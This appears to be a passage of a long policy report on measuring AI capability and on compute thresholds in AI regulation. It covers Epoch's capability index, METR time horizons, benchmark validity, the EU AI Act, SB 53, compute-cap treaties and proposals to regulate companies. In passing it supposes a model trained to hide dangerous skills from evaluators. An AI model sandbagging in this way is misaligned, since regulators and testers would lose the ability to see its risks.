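| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

The formula depends only on differences between capability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero, and its units are arbitrary too. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water.

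By late 2026 the leading models were well above the upper anchor. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Small differences between such scores mean little. In Epoch AI's data from August, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, but their 90% intervals overlapped almost entirely (159.3 to 165.8 and 159.0 to 164.9). Scores also change when new results are added, because the procedure re-estimates everything together. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, two points above Lee's figure for the same model.

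A ten-point gap, such as the one between Claude Fable 5.2 and Lee's figure for Fable 5.1, is large enough to be informative. In the formula, it multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor for each benchmark, about 2.2 for WeirdML and 8.2 for ARC-AGI. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so ten points also corresponds to almost nine months of progress at the frontier.

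On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150, Epoch AI explains, but a model's usefulness or danger need not increase in equal steps. A ten-point gap also can't be converted into a percentage difference in capability, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The higher-scoring model may be worse at some tasks, and models with equal scores can differ widely. In one set of Epoch AI's data, versions of Claude Opus 4.1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash all had an ECI of about 138.6, but they scored 40%, 64% and 73% on the same test of competition mathematics.

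### Capability as a profile

Differences like these have led some researchers to describe capability as a profile, with a separate level for each ability. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a test for artificial general intelligence, which it defines as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory, and each counts for 10% of the total. The areas are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities.

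GPT-4 scored 27% on this measure and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with this defect could score 90% overall and still behave like a person with amnesia. A factor analysis would not reveal the defect, because it relies on differences between models, and an ability that every model lacks produces none. Test scores can therefore show a strong general factor even when the models' abilities are very uneven.

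The equal weights are a choice, however, and another researcher might give reasoning more than 10%. A classification of human abilities also may not suit machines. A language model can be good at advanced mathematics but unable to remember yesterday's conversation, a combination that is rare in people.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*, also from 2025, Lexin Zhou and colleagues instead wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of natural science. Each scale has written descriptions of levels from 0 to 5 and above, which a language model used to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. A tested model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Each number in the resulting profile refers to a written description, so adding a new model does not change the scale.

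Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models and used the profiles to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. The predictions were right about 88% of the time for well-known models such as GPT-4o, and they were more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of questions than predictions from methods that did not use the scales. Some benchmarks did not measure what their names suggested. For example, civil service exam questions that supposedly tested logical reasoning also required specialised knowledge.

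The *ADELE technical blog*, about the same project, criticises factor analysis of language models. The method can only find abilities that the tests cover, and psychologists needed decades to assemble tests covering most of human intelligence. The blog also notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which conflicts with the single factor Ilić reported. The 18 scales don't depend on the sample of models, as factor analysis does, but they rely on people's judgement about which demands to include.

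The two approaches can be combined. Ho and colleagues found that their single number predicted results well on most benchmarks with enough data, but underestimated Claude models at programming and overestimated several of them on a test of recognising places from images. Epoch AI now also publishes scores for separate fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Lee found that Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, with 167. A single number is a reasonable summary of how advanced a general-purpose model is, but a poor guide to any one ability.

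### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has developed a measure of AI capability based on how long tasks take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, that took a person anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. They timed skilled people on the tasks, had AI models attempt them, and fitted a curve to show how each model's success rate fell as the human time increased.

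A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the study, had a 50% horizon of just under an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The curve has the same general shape as Epoch AI's, but it uses human working time instead of an inferred difficulty. This means a two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, while ratios between ECI scores have no particular meaning.

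The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. When Epoch AI launched the index, it reported that five extra points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon. Some of this agreement comes from the range of release dates, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

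A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish them in minutes. It doesn't necessarily mean the model can do any job that takes a person two hours, because the test tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a computer can check, while real work often involves unclear goals and other people. The horizon also depends on the field. In a later comparison, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software and reasoning tasks.

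The most serious limit is now the supply of long tasks. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 6 to 98 hours because the model could do nearly all of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored about 19 points higher on the ECI. To measure such models, testers need tasks that take people days or weeks, and they have to pay people to complete them.

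### Whether the tests measure what they claim

All of these measures depend on the quality of the tests. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. A test of reasoning has low construct validity if a model can pass it by remembering the answers, or fail it by formatting a correct answer wrongly.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The 29 expert reviewers found that many benchmarks were presented as measuring abstract properties, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that had no agreed definition. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. About 27% relied on questions chosen because they were convenient to collect. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that students take without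 calculators. Exam writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not show that a model can handle harder numbers.

Newer benchmarks have problems too. Mantell and Stewart reported in October 2026 that Epoch AI had reviewed eight of them and judged one sound and three flawed, while the other four provided too little information for a verdict. Combining many tests can average out unrelated errors, but not a weakness the tests share. If most benchmarks use short questions with clear answers, a general factor may partly reflect skill at answering such questions.

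One such weakness is contamination, in which test questions, or close copies of them, appear in the training data, so that a high score may reflect memory. Developers can also train on similar questions, as they can with the ARC puzzles. In Epoch AI's data on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 66%, while Meta's Llama 2-34B scored 42%, although the two had similar scores on the overall index. The scores alone don't show whether the Alibaba model is better at mathematics or its training included more questions like those in the test. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of models with downloadable weights optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate those models.

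A benchmark is saturated when it is too easy for the best models. They all score close to 100%, so their scores no longer show which is more capable. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in test design. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard is precise over a narrow range of capability. Varying the difficulty widely extends that range but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the measurements noisier.

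An index can replace saturated tests with harder ones, but high scores still cause problems. Epoch AI's formula never reaches 100%, so Epoch enters a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies 22 points. A model's other results should reduce the effect of this choice on its final score, but Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice still matters.

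### From a score to a legal threshold

These measures are also hard to use in legislation because someone has to test a finished model. Epoch AI includes a model in the ECI only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, and METR needs a model that can attempt its tasks. Before training, a developer can only forecast the results.

The second problem is that no point on these scales corresponds to a particular harm. An ECI of 150 means a model performs about as well as GPT-5 across a set of benchmarks. It does not show whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's network. A time horizon of eight hours is easier to understand, but the tasks used to measure it are mostly ordinary software work, and a dangerous project might need a skill they do not test.

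A threshold on a general index could also miss dangerous specialised systems. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. Epoch's separate cybersecurity index uses many benchmarks that the general one leaves out. Proposals for capability thresholds therefore usually refer to specific dangerous abilities, which testers must measure separately.

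## The case for using training compute as the trigger

Supporters of compute thresholds ask how a regulator can tell early on which few models deserve a closer look, which is a more modest goal than measuring capability directly. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute was the best measure available for this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which Heim wrote with Matteo Pistillo, Suzanne Van Arsdale and Christoph Winter, makes much the same case with more attention to law. Both works accept that compute is imperfect, but argue that every alternative lacks some property a first filter needs.

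### Six properties of training compute

The case for using training compute as a filter rests on an imperfect chain of correlations from compute to prediction error, then to capability, and then to risk. Heim and Koessler add that people use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so more people suffer if one fails. They acknowledge exceptions, including tasks on which larger models did worse for a time and abilities that seemed to appear abruptly. Still, they think the models trained with the most compute are the most likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before.

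Compute is also a single number that anyone can compare across chips and software. The quality of the training data matters, but it is much harder to quantify. Parameters are easy to count, but a mixture-of-experts design can add many of them without a matching gain in capability, and developers can delete some from a finished model with little loss. Pistillo and colleagues concede that the industry has no standard method for measuring compute, but Heim and Koessler consider the details unimportant because the compute used for notable models grows fourfold a year. At that rate, the 30% error that the European Commission tolerates equals a little over two months of growth.

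Developers can also estimate compute before training, early enough for a regulator to require precautions during the run. By contrast, nobody knows how many users a model will have until after release, although that number would be a good guide to how many people a failure could affect.

Outsiders can check a compute figure without learning a company's secrets. Cloud companies already bill customers for chip-hours, so a regulator could compare a developer's declaration with its invoices without seeing the data or the model's architecture. A developer that owns its data centres receives no such invoices, however. Some researchers propose building verification into the chips themselves. A claim about capability is harder to check, because the regulator would need access to the model and might have to repeat the tests, and two competent testers could still disagree.

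A developer could try to avoid regulation by using less compute, but with the same methods it would get a weaker model. Tests are easier to cheat, because a company could train a model to fail a test of dangerous skills while keeping the skills. Heim and Koessler count better algorithms as ordinary technical progress rather than evasion, though such algorithms do weaken a fixed threshold. Pistillo and colleagues are more worried about evasion. They mention creative accounting, outsourcing part of the work, moving to a country with looser rules, and shifting compute from training to inference, which can produce an equally capable system with less training compute. This last method matters more now than in 2024, because reasoning systems depend on extra compute at inference.

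Finally, compute reflects a developer's resources. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26. Few universities or small companies could afford either, so a high threshold would mostly affect firms that can pay for testing and legal advice. But the amount of compute a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually reaches smaller developers. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed this by covering a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if that compute also cost more than $100 million.

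### A filter rather than a verdict

None of this shows that a model above the threshold is dangerous, and neither work claims that it does. Pistillo and colleagues call the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Heim and Koessler propose that the cruder the measure, the less the duties attached to it should cost and the easier they should be to reverse. Expensive or permanent duties should depend on measures that track risk more closely, such as capability tests.

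Proponents of compute thresholds mainly want the government to know who is building the most advanced models, and want those companies to spend enough on understanding the risks. A developer planning a very large run would notify the regulator, secure its computers and test the model. If the tests found nothing worrying, it could drop the extra precautions. If they found, say, serious hacking ability, the test results, rather than the amount of compute, would determine which safeguards the model needed.

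Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. Any harm from a platform that size could reach many people, though such a platform isn't necessarily harmful.

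Heim and Koessler would not tie most AI law to training compute. A biased hiring tool can harm applicants whether its training took 10^20 operations or 10^26, so the rules for it should depend on how employers use it. Copyright and privacy rules should apply to general-purpose models of every size.

The right threshold depends on which mistake a legislator would rather make. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the training compute of the most advanced models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A threshold above that range would cover only future models, whose abilities are the hardest to predict, but might miss a dangerous existing model. A threshold below it would leave a margin of safety but burden many developers whose models turned out to be harmless. The number of models affected rises quickly as the threshold falls, and it has also grown over time. Only two models had used more than 10^23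 operations in 2017, but Pistillo and colleagues counted over 200 by the time they wrote.

### How legislators used the idea

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was the first government measure to use a training-compute threshold. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, the most powerful general-purpose models (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Secretary set permanent criteria, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to report their training plans, security measures, who held the model's weights, and the results of any red-team tests, in which experts try to find a model's dangerous abilities and flaws. The order did not require these tests, but Heim and Koessler point out that a company with no results to report would have looked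 irresponsible.

The order also required reports from anyone with a computing cluster theoretically capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, so the government would have known who could carry out a very large training run as well as who was planning one.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Specialised biological tools typically need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, and small scientific models can be dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues cite MegaSyn, a drug-design program. When researchers reversed its objective to favour toxicity, it generated tens of thousands of molecules within six hours, some of them known biochemical agents. Even so, Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold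 suits biology, because researchers had published little on scaling laws for these models, data quality seemed to matter more than for general-purpose ones, and many laboratories could afford the compute. Pistillo and colleagues add that regulators may find it hard to verify how much of a model's training data is biological.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By then the European Union had adopted a threshold with heavier consequences.

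Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can present evidence that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as one that does. The Commission bases that designation on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the model's capabilities, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU are registered users.

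Heim and Koessler think the European design mostly fits their idea of a filter, but they have two reservations. The duty to reduce risks goes further than compute alone can justify, so they want the detailed codes of practice to tie specific safeguards to test results. They also object that the Act requires the Commission to consider more efficient hardware, as well as better algorithms, when it amends the threshold. Better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same amount of compute. More efficient hardware only makes compute cheaper, so more developers can cross the threshold, but the models they train with a given amount of compute are no more capable.

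California returned to the threshold of 10^26 operations in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use that much compute. It must then publish basic information about each new model upon release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

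Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework has to explain how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk and what it does if they could. SB 53 thus follows the sequence that Heim and Koessler recommend, using compute and revenue to select developers and capability tests to guide the safeguards. New York's RAISE Act also combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with a revenue test.

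SB 53 also uses some of the advantages of compute as criteria for revising its definitions. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them. It has to consider how well people can tell, "before beginning to train or deploy a foundation model", whether the law will cover them. It must also aim for definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. Compute and the previous year's revenue do well on all these criteria, but a score on a capability test fails the first. The department can only advise the Legislature, whereas the European Commission can change its threshold itself.

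### Why 10^25 and 10^26

Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at either figure. Section 4.2 of the executive order includes no reason for its numbers, so the best clue to why they were chosen is how they compared with the models of the time. The American figure was about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4, and as of July 2024 no company had officially reported a model that exceeded it. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested the same number in 2023, before the order. According to outside estimates, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were both above the European figure.

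Heim and Koessler infer that the order was meant to warn officials about models more powerful than any in use, while the AI Act was meant to cover the most advanced models already on the market. The Act's wording supports this reading, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. In practice the two thresholds were not far apart, since the tenfold difference between them amounts to about 20 months of growth if training compute grows fourfold a year.

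Both figures are therefore relative to the frontier in 2023, which has since moved. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to update the criteria regularly, and the AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold without a new law. Pistillo and colleagues go further and recommend giving agencies a fixed schedule for reviews, because a survey found that US federal agencies were more likely to review a rule if they had a deadline.

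### Capping compute by treaty

Some researchers want governments to ban training above a set amount of compute, not just examine the models that exceed it, because they doubt that later tests would catch the danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where engineers can calculate risks from a long record of known failures. Tests for dangerous capabilities look for dangers that somebody has already thought of, so they can miss others. If the missed danger is a system that people can't control, discovering it after training may be too late.

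In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose limiting compute because they fear that an AI far more intelligent than people would cause human extinction. They would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. Heim and Koessler also use compute because of this uncertainty, but they want regulators to look more closely at large models, whereas Scher and colleagues think nobody should train them yet.

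The draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. It would also ban post-training of existing models above 10^23 operations, because many powerful models are already available to download and governments can't recall them. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods from an approved list. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

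An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), proposed the same upper limit, with a ban above 10^24 operations and safety regulation above 10^21. The ban would be reviewed annually, and both limits would fall as algorithms improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues concentrate on enforcement and don't propose a limit of their own, though they mention 10^25 as a figure common in other proposals. They describe chips with built-in limits on operations, licences that chips would need to keep working, and a global registry of chip owners. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, asks for a pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4.

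The proposed bans begin well below the levels at which the enacted laws start to apply to general-purpose models as potentially dangerous:

| Training compute above | What would happen, or happens |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | Safety regulation under Miotti's treaty |
| 10^22 | Approval and monitoring under Scher and colleagues' treaty |
| 10^23 | Reporting under Executive Order 14110, for biological models only (revoked) |
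| 10^24 | Ban under both treaties |
| 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk under the EU AI Act |
| 10^26 | Reporting under Executive Order 14110 (revoked); duties under SB 53 |

A ban at 10^24 FLOP would have ruled out GPT-4, which used roughly 20 times as much compute. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed the limit by mid-2025. They chose a low figure partly to allow for better algorithms, and they cite arms-control treaties that also set limits below existing levels. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

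The treaty's limits on hardware follow from its limits on training. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Running at half its maximum speed, a hidden cluster of that size could perform 10^22 operations, enough for a training run that requires approval, in about a week. It would need about two years to perform 10^24, enough for a banned run.

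A ban attaches the most drastic consequence to a crude measure, which Heim and Koessler advise against. They also recommend higher thresholds for stricter duties, whereas these treaties combine the strictest duty with some of the lowest thresholds. The disagreement is mainly about how bad mistakes would be. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary testing and paperwork, but if a ban catches it, the world loses whatever good the model would have done. Scher and colleagues accept that loss because they think a threshold set too high could end in extinction. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely, or expects tests to give enough warning, has little reason to accept it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

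### The link that both versions need

A compute threshold is useful only while compute remains a reasonable guide to capability. The main threat to that is better algorithms, which let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that progress in algorithms is equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a capability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, below even the European threshold.

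A compute threshold aimed at the frontier requires only that the models with the most compute are generally the most capable at any given time, and that somebody updates the figure. But it is unclear whether to raise or lower it. Lowering the threshold would keep it tied to the same level of capability, but would also bring in more small developers as that capability became cheaper to develop. Heim and Koessler would also consider raising it if experience showed that the models above it were safe, or if society became better at coping with them. They also assumed that improvements after pre-training would not let a model overtake rivals trained with orders of magnitude more compute. If that assumption fails, a threshold based on pre-training compute would pick out the wrong models.

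A ban needs a more stable link between compute and capability, because it is supposed to keep every developer below some dangerous level of capability for years or decades. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, then in a little over four years a training run of 10^22 operations could match what now takes 10^24, and 16 chips could complete it in a week. The treaty they propose would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable, and would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

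A regulator who is willing to revise the threshold can keep up only if the link between training compute and capability changes slowly. Heim and Koessler expect any weakening to be gradual. Scher and colleagues are less confident, and point to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. By one estimate, this one invention cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress.

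## The case against compute thresholds and for regulating developers instead

Some critics think the link between compute and capability is already changing too fast for a fixed threshold. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, set out this view in detail. Sara Hooker is a computer scientist who then led the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops language models. Cohere drew on the essay for a primer aimed at policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), and had a commercial interest in where governments set the line. The argument has four premises:

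1. The relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changing, because better data and methods let small models do what once took large ones.
2. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a new scale of compute, so nobody can justify one number over another.
3. Governments have not specified how to count FLOP, and developers can exploit the gaps.
4. Fixed thresholds suit quantities that follow a stable pattern, such as birth weight, and AI models do not.

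Hooker concludes that the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

### How well the premises hold up

Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from small models that outperform large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On a public leaderboard of downloadable models, the best score for a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

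These comparisons are based on parameters, but the laws set their thresholds in operations. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, an 8-billion-parameter model uses as much compute as a 180-billion-parameter one if it trains on 22.5 times as much text. Some of the improvement in small models may therefore come from extra compute. Also, none of Hooker's examples was among the most capable models of its time. The AI policy publication Transformer's reply to critics, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, points out that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Hooker's examples are a problem for a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability, but less of a problem for one meant to identify the most capable models.

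Compute also misses differences in risk between models trained with the same amount of it. A compute threshold treats two such models alike even if only one has had safety training. A user can also give a finished model sensitive biological documents to work from, which adds nothing to its training compute. Supporters of a two-stage system can answer that tests would reveal the missing safety training, but only models above the threshold would be tested.

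Hooker adds that some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, get worse as models grow, even when training uses far fewer than 10^25 operations. Transformer replies that compute thresholds are for "anticipated" risks, such as help with building a bioweapon, and that other rules should deal with present harms. The dispute is partly over priorities, since Hooker worries that governments with few technical staff will spend their time on hypothetical models and neglect the ones people already use.

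The premise that abilities are unpredictable is widely accepted, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Hooker's. Heim and Koessler see the same uncertainty as a reason to inspect the largest models first, though it gives no reason to prefer 10^26 to, say, 3 × 10^25. Hooker is right that no government has justified its threshold scientifically, but that objection is much stronger against a ban than against a duty to notify a regulator and run tests.

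Hooker lists cases where the early rules left open how to count training compute. A developer might combine several separately trained models, or continue training a model that another company started. A developer could also avoid the American order's lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological data below half of the training data. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded that threshold sixfold without seeming clearly more dangerous than earlier ones.

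Better rules can close some of these gaps. The European Commission's guidelines already cover synthetic training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for a common standard, partly to prevent gaming and partly so that developers don't avoid safety work because it adds to their compute total. FLOP's flaws as a measure are therefore a reason to write better definitions, unless training methods change faster than regulators can revise them.

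### Moving thresholds and composite indices

Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with a relative one. The European Union defines the risk of poverty this way, as an income below 60% of the median, so the line rises with incomes. Regulators would examine the top 5 to 10% of AI models each year, perhaps ranking biological and general-purpose models separately. The ranking would use an index that combines compute with other measures, such as tests for specific dangers that worry the government.

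A relative threshold would not go out of date the way a fixed one does. Michelle Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A percentile threshold would keep the regulator's workload steadier and ensure that some models already in use receive scrutiny.

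But a developer about to start training could not know whether its model would end up in the top 5%, because that depends on what its competitors release. The result also depends on which models the regulator counts. The top 5% of 200 models is ten models, but adding 10,000 modified versions of downloadable models would raise that to about 500. A model's rank doesn't measure how dangerous it is, so the regulator would examine the top models even if they were harmless and ignore lower-ranked ones even if they were dangerous. The regulator could fix the timing problem by using last year's models to set this year's compute threshold, but it would still be using compute as the measure.

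The index has a similar drawback, because its test results would be available only after training. Someone must also decide how much each component counts, and a developer near the cutoff would have a reason to dispute that decision. Maldonado wants Congress to give a similar job to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

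### The California report's four kinds of threshold

After vetoing Senate Bill 1047 in September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice on governing AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, compared four kinds of threshold:

| Basis of the threshold | Example | When a developer can know the figure | Main difficulty |
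|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Before training | Misses small firms with powerful models; catches large firms that are only trying out AI |
| Cost | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Weak guide to risk; needs frequent updating |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After training | Little agreement on which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers of downloadable models may not know |

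They recommend starting from the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to spare startups could use headcount or revenue. One that wants to prevent misuse could test for the relevant abilities, and one that fears widespread disruption could count users. The legislature should then check when each figure becomes available, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Bommasani and colleagues say an earlier AI rule in New York showed that a law can fail if companies alone decide whether it covers them.

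Heim and Koessler regard compute as easier to verify than capability. Bommasani and colleagues partly disagree, noting that an outsider may be able to repeat a risk test, whereas checking compute may require monitoring a developer's computers.

They advise legislators not to use compute alone. If it is used at all, it may work best as an inexpensive initial filter, and it may still be the best of the cost measures. This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend, but less enthusiastic. Legislators should also be able to adjust the threshold or replace the measure itself. The AI Act is a good example, because the Commission can consider other criteria and a scientific panel can alert it to risky models below the threshold. A draft of the report drew more than 60 responses. Some respondents called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted a firmer rejection, but all who discussed them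 acknowledged serious flaws.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a more radical proposal, which is to regulate companies instead of models. Legal duties would fall on the few companies at the frontier and apply to everything they do in developing AI. The paper's sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and the paper suggests that a legislature could count only spending on compute.

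Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than like drugs, because developers continually modify their models and connect them to other systems. American regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug changes little once it has left the factory, but they supervise banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky.

Regulating developers would cover small models from large companies. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, along with the much smaller o1-mini. O1-mini beat many leading models at programming and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. A company can also run hundreds of small models together, and the group may be more dangerous than one large model. Or it may have a capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and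 a weaker model that has it. A rule applied to each model separately could miss the risk of combining them.

Other dangers don't come from a model's properties. A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own system, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety software. Regulators could require companies to protect their secrets and vet their staff.

A company-based trigger also avoids some hard questions about how to count training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a failed experiment during training should count towards the total, and what happens if a model keeps learning after release. They also imagine a model above the threshold inventing a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a successor that falls below the threshold. Under their proposal, none of these questions affects whether the company is covered. The law also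 doesn't need to define a "new" model, because the company could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found.

They object to capability thresholds for a different reason. If discovering a dangerous ability brought a developer under the law, the developer would have an incentive not to look for one. A spending threshold removes this incentive, at least for deciding which companies the law covers.

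Spending is also hard to define, though. The sample law counts research aimed at models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", a phrase that lawyers could interpret in different ways. A company that uses the same chips for research and for serving customers would have to divide the cost between them. Courts and auditors may find these familiar accounting problems easier than questions about FLOP, but companies could still manipulate the figures.

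The $1 billion figure is also high compared with the cost of a single model. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, so a company that spent money on nothing else could complete 14 such runs for less than $1 billion. Real companies also pay for staff and experiments, but a lean one could cross California's compute threshold while spending well under $1 billion.

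Bommasani and colleagues raise this objection to developer thresholds in general, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built highly influential models. They also note that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as headcount, and they warn against generic measures that ignore the nature of the AI industry. A threshold based only on AI research spending would exclude a supermarket chain with a small AI team, but it would still miss a capable developer that spends little.

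Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if dangerous abilities spread to many models behind the frontier, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. A second set of rules could cover the smaller developers if there were only a few of them. If there were more, they admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work, so they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

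They are more confident about companies that split themselves up to stay below the threshold. Courts can already disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners in some cases, and banking regulators treat firms under common control as one. With so few companies at the frontier, an artificial split would be easy to spot. A genuine spin-off is harder to deal with. If researchers leave a large laboratory and start an independent company with its own investors, nobody controls both firms, and the new one may be small but highly skilled. The law would cover it early only if it planned to spend $1 billion and the regulator found out.

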